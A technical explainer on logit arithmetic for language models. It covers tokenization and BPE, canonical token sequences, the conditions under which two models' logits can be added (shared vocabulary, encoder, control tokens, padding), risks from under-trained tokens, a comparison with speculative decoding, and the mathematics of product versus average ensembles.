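# Combining the logits of small and large language models: shared vocabularies and the conditions for validity

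## What are tokens, vocabularies and logits?

Logit arithmetic is a way of combining language models while they generate text. A language model generates text one piece at a time, and at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every piece that could come next. When several models score the same pieces, a program can add or subtract their weighted scores and draw the next piece from the result. Typically one model is large and the others are small, and the combined scores approximate those the large model would produce if it had received training that only a small one has had.

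Tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or a style of answering. It costs far more for a large model than for a small one. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) describes the cost of training large models to reason at length as prohibitive, while small ones need only modest computing power. Sometimes tuning is impossible because a company keeps a model's weights (its internal parameters) private and releases only its predictions. The method in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) is designed to work from those predictions alone.

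### How a tokenizer splits text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is the fixed, numbered list of all the tokens it can use. A separate program, the tokenizer, encodes text into a sequence of token numbers for the model to read and decodes the numbers the model generates back into text.

Most tokenizers today use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from data compression to handle rare words in machine translation, because a list of whole words always omits some. The procedure starts with single characters as its symbols. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol, and repeats these steps for as many merges as the designer wants. The finished vocabulary contains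 the starting symbols plus one token for each merge.

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* illustrates byte-pair encoding with four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. The starting symbols are the ten letters in those words and an end-of-word marker. The first merge joins *r* to the marker. The next two build *lo* and then *low*, and the fourth joins *e* to the merged *r* and marker. These four merges bring the vocabulary to fifteen symbols. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters, adds the marker and applies the merges in the same order. *Lower*, which is not one of the four words, becomes two tokens, *low* and a word-final *er*.

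Real tokenizers run the same procedure with tens or hundreds of thousands of merges. Many start from the 256 byte values instead of letters, so they can encode any string in any script. They also split the text into chunks beforehand, roughly at the spaces between words, and never merge across a split. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports that vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, to 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

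Vocabularies differ between developers in both length and numbering. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) covers three recent ones: Qwen3.8's has 248,077 entries in use, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash's has 200,061 and MiniCPM5-2B's has 130,560. All three include a token for each single byte, but number these tokens differently. The capital letter A is number 32 for Qwen3.8, 65 for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and 54 for MiniCPM5-2B. The rules for splitting text also differ. Qwen3.8's tokenizer splits a long number into single digits, while MiniMax's keeps up to three digits together.

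### One text, many token sequences

Decoding only joins the tokens' texts together, so many token sequences decode to the same text. GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for *the* (number 1169), *th* (400), *he* (258) and each single letter, so there are four ways to write the word: *the*, *th|e*, *t|he* and *t|h|e*. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). Even the short string "Hello, world" has hundreds (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

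Encoding is deterministic, so GPT-2's tokenizer always returns 1169 for *the*. The order of the merges determines the result, which is not always the one a reader would guess. Vieira and colleagues give the example of *Thing*, which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into *T* and *hing*, although *Th* and *ing* are both in the vocabulary. GPT-2's token numbers follow the order of the merges, and *hing* (722) comes before *Th* (817). When the tokenizer reaches the merge for *Th*, the *h* is already part of *hing*.

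A token sequence is valid, or canonical, if the tokenizer would itself produce it for that text. The test is a round trip: decode the sequence, encode the resulting text, and check whether the same tokens come back. For a token sequence T, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, write the condition as

$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(T)) = T.$$

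The one-token sequence [1169] passes. The sequence [400, 68], which is *th|e*, fails because it decodes to *the*, which encodes to [1169]. The reverse round trip, from text to tokens and back, always returns the original text. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* that most token sequences are invalid. For BPE, Hayase and colleagues prove that a sequence is valid exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens in it is valid, so it can be checked one pair at a time.

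Validity matters because all of a model's training text normally goes through the encoder first, so training covers only one of the four ways of writing *the*. A model's predictions after an invalid sequence are still often usable. When Zheng and colleagues re-split the prompts of 20 benchmarks at random, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance and OLMo2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%, with an instruction-tuned Llama model in between. Models without instruction tuning did much worse, and produced misspelt and barely readable text after prompts split into single characters.

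### The token state space

Generation begins with a prompt in token form. The model takes the token sequence so far, called the prefix, and computes a prediction for the next token. A sampling program picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer prefix. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop as a decision process. The state is the prefix, the choice is one token from the vocabulary, and the next state is the prefix with that token appended. Only the picking is random, since a given prefix and token always lead to the same new prefix. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same set-up and specifies that any token in the vocabulary can be chosen at every state, and that the process ends at a special end-of-sequence token or at a length limit.

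The token state space consists of all the prefixes that a vocabulary can spell, valid or not, and each prefix has the same set of possible next tokens. For example, leaving aside the end token, a vocabulary of three tokens, {cat, dog, fish}, gives one empty prefix, three prefixes of one token, nine of two and 27 of three. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion prefixes of two tokens.

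This map depends only on the vocabulary, not on a model's size, architecture or training data. All models with the same vocabulary therefore have the same states and choices, even when their predictions differ. Developers often use one vocabulary for a whole family of models. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2 models of every size use the same 151,643 regular tokens and three control tokens.

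*Select to Think* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two Qwen2.5 models that share a vocabulary, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. At points where the models' predictions diverged on the same prefixes, the large model's preferred token was among the small model's eight most likely tokens in 95% of cases. This comparison is direct because the large model's preferred token is also in the small model's vocabulary. If the vocabularies differed, the small model might not have that token.

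### From logits to probabilities

At each prefix a model outputs one number for every entry in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one means a likelier token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. For token *i* with logit $z_i$,

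$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, use this definition for ordinary classifiers and language models alike, with the vocabulary in the place of the classes.

Suppose a model gives the tokens cat, dog and fish the logits 2, 1 and 0 after some prefix. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every token some probability after every prefix. Vieira and colleagues identify this as the reason models give invalid sequences some probability, though usually only a small amount.

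Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The term after the minus sign has the same value for every token. In the example it is log 11.107, or 2.408, and the log-probabilities are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. A log-probability is therefore a logit minus a constant that depends on the model and the prefix.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Adding *c* multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. For example, the logits (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities as (2, 1, 0). The number can vary from prefix to prefix without affecting the text, so Rafailov and colleagues describe the logits as having a free parameter.

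The difference between two tokens' logits at the same prefix determines their relative probability. Cat is $e^{2-1}$, or about 2.7, times as likely as dog, whether the logits are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. A logit of 12 from one model may therefore represent the same confidence as a logit of 2 from another. Multiplying the logits changes the probabilities because it changes the differences. For example, doubling (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) raises the probability of cat from 0.665 to 0.867.

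A second model with the same three-token vocabulary might give the logits (1, 2, 0) after the same prefix. Its highest logit is for dog, while the first model's is for cat, and both models give fish the lowest logit. Adding the logits token by token gives (3, 3, 0).

| | cat | dog | fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First model, probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
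| Second model, logits | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second model, probabilities | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Sum of logits | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Probabilities from the sum | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.024 |

The differences between the cat and dog logits cancel, so the two tokens are equally probable. The probability of fish drops from 0.090 in each model to 0.024 in the combination, because fish has the lowest logit in both models and adding the logits adds the gaps.

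Adding log-probabilities instead of logits gives the same result here. The two models' log-probabilities sum to −1.815, −1.815 and −4.815, which is (3, 3, 0) with 4.815 subtracted from each entry, so softmax gives the same three probabilities. Each model's log-probabilities differ from its logits by a constant, and these constants combine into a single number that cancels in the softmax. The same holds when the sum includes weights or minus signs. This is useful when a model's owner publishes log-probabilities but not logits. Liu and colleagues worked with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in this way, using log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step.

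## What must two models share before their logits can be added?

In the cat, dog and fish example, we can add the two lists of logits because cat comes first in both, dog second and fish third. The calculation uses nothing else about the models, so a program can add logits whenever each position refers to the same token in every list.

### Why the models' insides can differ

Inside a model, a neural network first condenses the prefix into a list of *d* numbers called the hidden state, *h*. The model then multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix *W*, which has one row for each vocabulary entry and *d* columns:

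$$\ell = Wh.$$

The result, $\ell$, is the list of logits. Each token's logit comes from combining its own row of *W* with *h*.

The hidden size *d* varies within a family. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish model files, gives a hidden size of 5,120 and 64 layers for a model built on Qwen2.5-32B. Another file, with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, gives 1,536 and 28 layers. The two models' hidden states can't be meaningfully added, because they have different lengths and their positions don't correspond. But each model's own *W* converts its hidden state into one score per token, and these scores can be added because they mean the same thing in both models.

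*W* also restricts the logits that a model can produce. It has only *d* columns, so the logits can fill at most *d* dimensions of a space that has one dimension per token, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) had already shown in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that a model with too small a *d* cannot match every distribution that occurs in real text, however good the rest of the network is.

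*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the restriction with a model that has three tokens and a hidden size of one. Suppose such a model's *W* is the single column (2, 1, 0), for cat, dog and fish. If *h* is 1, the logits are (2, 1, 0) and cat is the most likely token. If *h* is −1, they are (−2, −1, 0) and fish is the most likely. Dog is always in the middle, so no hidden state can put it first. Adding a tuning shift of (0, 2, 0) from a pair of small models to the logits for *h* = 1 gives (2, 3, 0), which is outside the subspace that the target model can reach alone and gives dog a probability of 0.71.

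For a target model *L*, a small tuned model *S* and a small untuned model *S*₀, the sum is

$$W_L h_L + W_S h_S - W_{S_0} h_{S_0}.$$

The combined logits can span at most as many dimensions as the three hidden sizes added together. With one Qwen2.5-32B and two 1.5B models, the limit is 5,120 + 1,536 + 1,536 = 8,192. If tuning left the small model's output matrix unchanged, the two small models share one matrix and the limit drops to 6,656. Yang and colleagues used the same reasoning about a single model. Averaging several hidden states before multiplying by one output matrix *W* is equivalent to using one hidden state, so it adds no dimensions.

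The extra dimensions probably matter little in practice. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a model with a hidden size of two or more can, given a suitable output matrix, identify the most likely token and match its probability to any accuracy. Some matrices still prevent a token from ever being the single most likely, whatever the hidden size. If a token's row is a weighted average of other tokens' rows, as dog's is in the example, its logit is the same average of their logits and can never exceed the largest of them. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) tested output matrices of limited rank on several trained models. Predictions became noticeably worse only when the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the model's size. Both Qwen models are above that. The subspace argument does show that logit arithmetic can produce distributions that no hidden state of the target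 would give, so it is not equivalent to adjusting that hidden state.

### The same numbers for the same strings

Each token ID must stand for the same string in every model whose logits are added. Models in the same family usually meet this condition because their developer trained them with the same tokenizer, but belonging to the same family is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Liu and colleagues require only a shared vocabulary for proxy-tuning, their method of adding a small model's tuning to a large one. The two models need not come from the same developer, because unrelated developers reuse tokenizers. For example, Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of tokenizer faults, mention that GPT-J 6B and Microsoft's Phi-2, two independent models, both use GPT-2's tokenizer. Liu and colleagues also note that companies often publish the tokenizers of models they otherwise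 keep private. OpenAI does so for GPT-4, which makes it possible to build a small open model with the same vocabulary.

Belonging to the same family isn't enough either, because developers change vocabularies between generations. Meta's Llama 2 models have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens, while its Llama 3 models have 128,256, so a small Llama 2 model can't guide a large Llama 3 model without some conversion. The table gives the number of logits for some open models. The 2026 figures come from *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

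| Models | Logits per prefix |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 32,000 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B and 70B | 128,256 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 151,936 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 152,064 |
| Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, 27B | 248,320 |
| Gemma (2024), 2B and 7B | 256,000 |
| Gemma 4, 31B and E4B | 262,144 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 |

The tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and the newest Qwen models differ as sharply as those of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The merges file is 1.67 MB for Qwen2.5-32B and 3.35 MB for Qwen3.5-2B, according to Qwen's listings.

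Two vocabularies of the same size can also contain different tokens. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both have 32,000 tokens, but Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's vocabulary includes many strings of punctuation ending in a carriage return, which are the main source of its poorly trained tokens. Vocabularies built from the same tokenizer can differ too. The Llama 3 and Qwen tokenizers both extend cl100k, OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but each developer added tens of thousands of different tokens.

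### The same way of splitting text

Two models can have identical lists of tokens and still split text differently. Chijiwa and colleagues define a tokenizer as a vocabulary, an encoder and a decoder. A matching vocabulary guarantees only that each token ID decodes to the same text. The encoder also depends on the merges, their order and the rules for splitting text before merging. Software libraries can store these parts separately. Keras' *Qwen3_5Tokenizer*, for example, takes the token table and the list of merges as separate inputs.

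Stability AI's StableLM2 is an example. Land and Bartolo describe its tokenizer as a slightly modified cl100k that splits numbers into single digits. Tokens for longer numbers are still in the vocabulary, but a correct encoder never produces them. Suppose a program combines StableLM2 with a model that uses the original cl100k, and the next piece of text should be 123. The original cl100k encodes this as one token, so the model using it gives *123* a high logit, while StableLM2 gives *1* a high logit. Both predictions are correct and consistent with the same text, but adding the logits treats them as a disagreement.

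Removing a single merge can have a similar effect. Tang and colleagues deleted merges from the tokenizer of Qwen3.8-27B without changing its vocabulary. After they deleted the merge that builds the fragment *rastructure*, the encoder split *Infrastructure* into three tokens instead of producing its single token. The model then failed a test it had previously passed, which involved repeating the word, spelling it and giving its length. Deleting the merges for all problem tokens made 6.5% of Qwen's previously normal tokens fail, and 9.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

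Even the version of the tokenizer library matters. The tokenizer for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models has over 200 tokens that the current encoder never produces, all for combinations of spaces and line breaks. Land and Bartolo found that many of these tokens occurred in OLMo's training data, and traced part of the discrepancy to a change in version 0.14 of the library.

During generation, the program appends the same token number to every model's prefix, so the prefixes stay identical. The program can therefore still compute the sum when the models' encoders differ, but at least one model will be processing or scoring token splits that were rare in its training.

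### Control tokens and chat templates

Besides ordinary text tokens, a vocabulary contains control tokens, which mark things like the end of a document or the start of a user's message. Developers add these more freely than ordinary tokens. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, Qwen2.5 kept Qwen2's ordinary tokens but raised the number of control tokens from three to 22, for a total of 151,665 tokens. Of the 22, two are for chat, two for calling tools, 11 for images and six for code, and one marks the end of a document.

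Numbering starts at zero, so Qwen2.5's last token is number 151,664. A later tokenizer of the same type, listed in Hugging Face's *How to understand the special tokens?*, adds tokens 151,665 to 151,668, which mark the start and end of a tool's response and of a passage of reasoning. A Qwen2.5 model has output rows at these positions but no tokens for them. If its logits were combined with those of a reasoning model that uses the later tokenizer, the reasoning model's score for the end-of-reasoning token would be combined with a meaningless number from Qwen2.5.

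Two models may also use different markers to stop. Qwen's training data has one marker after each document and another after each turn of a conversation. An untuned model mostly learns to stop with the document marker, and a chat model with the turn marker. If the program recognises only one, the combined models may continue past the end of the answer.

A chat template is the fixed format that places control tokens around each message. Qwen's documentation calls it crucial to use the template designed for the model. When a small chat model guides a large untuned one, the two work best with different formats of the same question. The program can format the question separately for each model, append the same partial answer, and still add the logits, because the possible next tokens are the same. But the logits are then computed from slightly different prompts, so their sum includes the effect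 of the formatting as well as the difference between the models.

Some of these differences are easy to overlook. Qwen2.5's template adds a default opening message that introduces the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, so a program that applies the template to only one model gives that model an extra instruction. Length limits can also cause a mismatch. The configuration file for the 32B-based model sets a limit of 131,072 tokens, while the one with the 1.5B model's dimensions sets a limit of 32,768. When a text exceeds the lower limit, the small model must either run past that limit or lose part of the text that the large model still has.

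### Output layers longer than the vocabulary

In the table above, Qwen2.5's 1.5B and 32B models both have 151,665 tokens but different numbers of logits, 151,936 and 152,064. The extra logits come from padding, which adds 271 unused rows to the small model's output matrix and 399 to the large one's. A user, Mikasaka, raised the same discrepancy in the older Qwen1.5 models in *Why 72B model has different vocab size comparing with other models?*. A member of the Qwen team confirmed that the vocabularies are the same and said that training a larger model across many devices requires padding. According to another reply, 152,064 is divisible by 256.

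Developers often pad the matrix so that it has more rows than the tokenizer has tokens. In *"vocab_size" is inconsistent with tokenizer.get_vocab()*, DeepSeek's staff listed three sizes for one model: 32,000 ordinary tokens, 32,022 tokens including special ones, and 32,256 matrix rows. In *Why is config.vocab_size != tokenizer.vocab_size?*, another model's developers said they had padded from 100,277 to 100,352 for speed and to leave space for tokens that users might add in later tuning.

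Logit lists padded to different lengths cannot be added directly. The remedy is to cut every list to the tokens in use, 151,665 for Qwen2.5, before applying softmax. Extending the shorter list with zeros is not safe, because a zero logit can give an unused entry a high probability. For example, the logits (−10, −11, −12) give cat, dog and fish the same probabilities as (2, 1, 0), but appending a zero to the first list for a fourth, unused entry makes that entry about 22,000 times as likely as cat.

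Cutting works only if the extra rows are unused. Rakuten 7B, which Rakuten derived from an existing model, has a vocabulary extended for Japanese. Land and Bartolo list it at 48,000 tokens, while Mistral's 7B model, which has the same architecture, has 32,000. Cutting Rakuten 7B's list to 32,000 would remove the tokens added for Japanese, and the model would have to write Japanese in smaller pieces than it normally uses.

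### Tokens that the models hardly saw in training

A token ID can stand for the same string in both models and still have a useless logit. Developers usually build a tokenizer before training the model, often from different text, so some tokens hardly occur in the model's training data. The best-known example is *SolidGoldMagikarp*, with a leading space, in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo explain that training adjusts every row of the output matrix at every step. Rows for tokens that are never the right answer all move in a similar direction, and their logits become very negative. In the separate input matrix, the vectors for unseen tokens keep their small starting values or shrink towards zero. Both effects can be used to find under-trained tokens without access to the training data. The unused padding rows are a useful reference because they match no token in that data. *How Many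 Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* compares the tokens for single bytes with these rows to estimate how much training each token had.

Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens that looked most suspicious in each model and prompted the model to repeat them. If the probability of the correct token stayed below 1%, they counted it as confirmed. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. The counts differ even between models with the same tokenizer:

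| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 / 993 |
| Gemma | Gemma 2B | 3,161 / 5,117 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 800 / 5,117 |

GPT-NeoX has few of these tokens because its developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same data. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained their model on different data. The Gemma figures show that a small model can have many more of these tokens than a large one from the same family. Tang and colleagues find the same in 2026 models with a broader test, which requires a model to spell a token and count its characters as well as repeat it. On this test, 48,287 tokens fail in Gemma 4 E4B and 36,045 in Gemma 4 31B. Part of that gap reflects the smaller model's weaker spelling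 and counting, since on repetition alone the figures are 23,464 and 21,740.

In logit arithmetic, under-trained tokens are risky because of the subtraction. Suppose the small tuned model gives such a token a logit of −30 and the small untuned model gives it −42. Both values mean only that the token is very unlikely, but their difference adds 12 to the target's logit, which multiplies the token's odds by about 160,000. Tuning often leaves such logits nearly unchanged, so a gap this large may be rare, but nothing in training rules it out. If the token is also under-trained in the target model, its very low logit there gives some protection.

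Which text is affected depends on the vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three code models and found that most under-trained tokens in CodeGemma and Qwen2.5 Coder were non-Latin words or characters, while 44% of those in StarCoder2 were variable names or parts of them. A pair of models that works well on English prose may therefore have trouble with source code or Korean.

### How speculative decoding differs

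Speculative decoding also pairs a small model with a large one and usually needs a shared vocabulary, but it is used to generate text faster. The small model drafts several tokens, the large model checks them all in one pass, and the program keeps only those before the first rejection. According to the vLLM software project (2025), the final text has the same distribution as the large model's own, and delays shrink by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

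The usual rule for random sampling compares the two models' probabilities for the drafted token. If the large model's probability *p* is at least the small model's *q*, the program accepts the token. Otherwise it accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose *p* exceeds *q*, with probability proportional to *p* − *q*.

If the first model from the earlier example is the large one, the large model's probabilities for cat, dog and fish are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the small model's are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The program accepts every draft of cat or fish. It accepts a draft of dog with probability 0.245/0.665, or 37% of the time, so the total probability of outputting dog is 0.245. The program drafts dog and rejects it with probability 0.420, and then it always chooses cat, the only token whose probability is higher in the large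 model. Cat's total probability is therefore 0.245 + 0.420 = 0.665. The result is exactly the large model's distribution, whereas adding the logits gave 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024.

The small model's poor guesses slow generation here, since the program rejects 42% of its drafts, but they don't change the output distribution. In logit arithmetic, every score from the small model affects the result, including the wrong ones.

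Software for speculative decoding checks vocabularies, sometimes too crudely. According to its documentation, vLLM requires a shared vocabulary by default but has an option for unequal ones. One Hugging Face user tried to pair Qwen2.5-32B with the 0.5B model, and vLLM rejected the pair because their vocabularies were padded to different sizes. The user then changed the size in the small model's configuration file to 152,064, which caused a new error because the stored matrix still had its old number of rows. A size check like this rejects a compatible pair, and would accept Llama 2 with Mistral, whose vocabularies are the same size but contain different tokens.

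### How to test a pair

A reader can use a short program to check whether a target model and a small model share what they need for their logits to be added. A second small model, the tuned or untuned version of the first, needs the same checks.

1. Look up every token number in both tokenizers, including control tokens, and compare the strings. Don't rely on the sizes in the configuration files. If the lists differ only in padding, note the number of tokens in use. If they differ elsewhere, the pair needs a conversion between vocabularies.
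2. Encode the same texts with both tokenizers and compare the numbers. Include long numbers, source code, repeated spaces, carriage returns, emoji and several scripts. Then decode each token on its own and encode it again, as Land and Bartolo do. The tokens that fail to come back should be the same for both models.
3. Print the complete prompt that each model receives, in token numbers, after the program has applied any template. Look for default messages, different stopping markers and text cut off by a length limit.
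4. Run each model on a short prefix and count the logits. Cut each list to the tokens in use before adding.
5. Encode a page of ordinary text with the target's tokenizer, give the numbers to the small model, and calculate the average log-probability it assigns to each next token. Repeat with the small model's own tokenizer. A much worse result with the target's numbers means that the vocabularies or the splitting rules don't match.
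6. Use the small untuned model in both small positions, so that its logits cancel. The probabilities must equal the target's own, apart from rounding. This exposes faults in the code, such as one model running a token behind the others. It can't expose mismatched vocabularies, because those errors cancel too.
7. Search each model for under-trained tokens, and record how often the combined models generate one on the kind of text they are meant for. If a token appears much more often than in the target's own output, exclude it or leave its logit unshifted.

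## What do adding, averaging and subtracting predictions each compute?

Adding two models' logits multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a program combines several models, giving model *k* the weight $w_k$, and model *k* gives token *i* the logit $z_{k,i}$ and the probability $p_{k,i}$. Each logit is a log-probability plus a constant, so raising *e* to the weighted sum gives

$$e^{\sum_k w_k z_{k,i}} = C \prod_k p_{k,i}^{\,w_k},$$

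where *C* is the same for every token. *C* cancels in the softmax, so the combined probability is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_k p_{k,i}^{\,w_k},$$

where *Z* is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. A distribution of this form is a product of models. In the cat, dog and fish example both weights were 1. The products are 0.665 × 0.245 = 0.163 for cat, the same for dog, and 0.090 × 0.090 = 0.008 for fish. Dividing by their total gives 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024, as adding the logits did.

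Averaging models means taking a weighted mean of their probabilities, with positive weights that sum to one. In the same example, equal weights give 0.455, 0.455 and 0.090. Both models gave fish a probability of 0.090, so its average is also 0.090, unlike its probability in the product.

### Products against averages

The two rules differ most when the models' predictions conflict. Suppose model A gives cat, dog and fish the probabilities 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001, and model B gives them 0.001, 0.099 and 0.900. With weights of one half each, the average is 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, so a high probability from one model is enough to keep a token likely. The normalised product is 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19. Dog becomes the most likely token, although neither model ranks it first, because a very low probability from either model sharply reduces a token's probability in the product.

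Both rules belong to one family, the generalised means. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, write it with a single parameter τ:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)^{\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}.$$

Setting τ to 1 gives the average, and letting τ approach 0 gives the product. At the extremes of τ, the formula takes the smallest or the largest of the models' probabilities for each token. The table shows six members of the family applied to models A and B. The last column gives the measure of distance from the models that each member minimizes.

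| τ | Name | cat | dog | fish | Distance from model *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | largest log(*P*/*p*ₖ) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | sum of (*P* − *p*ₖ)²/*p*ₖ |
| 0 | Product | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | sum of *P* log(*P*/*p*ₖ) |
| 1 | Average | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | sum of *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*P*) |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.46 | sum of (*p*ₖ − *P*)²/*P* |
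| ∞ | Maximum | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 | largest log(*p*ₖ/*P*) |

The methods in the middle four rows minimise the weighted sum of the distances, and those in the two extreme rows minimise the distance from the furthest model. Chan and colleagues prove that all these distances also belong to one family, the α-divergences, with α = 1 − τ.

The rows for the product and the average use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in opposite directions. For two distributions *P* and *Q* it is

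$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A term is large where *P* is sizeable and *Q* is close to zero. The product minimises the mean divergence from the combined distribution to the models, so it gives little probability to any token that at least one model rates as very unlikely. The average minimises the mean divergence from the models to the combined distribution, so it keeps some probability on every token that at least one model rates as likely. For models A and B, the mean divergence from the combined distribution to the models is 1.84 for the product and 2.44 for the average. From the models to the combined distribution, it is 1.22 for the product and 0.62 for the average.

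For the product the proof takes one line. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, derive it for next-token predictions. When the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_k w_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_k) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\prod_k p_k(x)^{w_k}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\text{product}) - \log Z.$$

*Z* does not depend on *P*, so the total is smallest when the divergence from the product is zero, that is, when *P* equals the product.

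### An average cannot be more accurate than its better model

Suppose each model answers a question by writing a complete text, and model *k* writes a correct one with probability $a_k$. An average of the models over whole texts gives text *x* the probability $\sum_k w_k p_k(x)$. Adding this up over the correct texts gives the average's accuracy:

$$\sum_{x\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x) = \sum_k w_k a_k \le \max_k a_k.$$

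Drawing a text from the average of the models' probabilities for whole texts is equivalent to choosing one model at random, according to the weights, and letting it write the whole answer. If one model is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, an equal average is right 55% of the time. Chan and colleagues use this argument to explain why methods that average probabilities often do worse than the better model alone.

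The bound applies to answers drawn at random, and choosing the most probable answer can do better. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.4 and put the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong answer, which is different for each model. Each model's top answer is wrong, but the average gives the right answer 0.4 and each wrong one 0.3, so its top answer is correct.

A normalized product can give the right answer a higher probability than either model does. Suppose one model gives the right answer and two wrong ones probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. Averaging leaves the right answer at 0.50. The product with weights of one half raises it to 0.78, because each wrong answer gets a probability of only 0.01 from one of the models.

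A product can also be less accurate than the worse of the two models. Suppose there are two correct wordings and one wrong answer, with probabilities of 0.59, 0.01 and 0.40 in one model and 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40 in the other. Each model is right 60% of the time, but they prefer different wordings. Both give substantial probability only to the wrong answer, so the product, taken as a normalized geometric mean, is right only 28% of the time. A product therefore helps when models make different mistakes and phrase correct answers alike. Chan and colleagues found that products and minimums were consistently more accurate than averages in their experiments.

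### What the weights add up to

A quick way to test any set of weights is to suppose all the models give the same distribution *p*. The product is then *p* raised to the sum of the weights. The table shows the result when two models both give cat, dog and fish the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

| Weights | Sum | cat | dog | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
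| 2 and −1 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 and −2 | −1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |

When two models predict the same distribution *p*, combining their logits with weights that sum to one returns *p*. Setting both weights to 1 returns *p* squared, renormalized, which shifts probability toward the likely tokens even though the second model added no information. Weights that sum to zero return a uniform distribution, so each token in a vocabulary of 150,000 is equally likely to be picked. A negative sum reverses the ranking, so the least likely token becomes the most likely.

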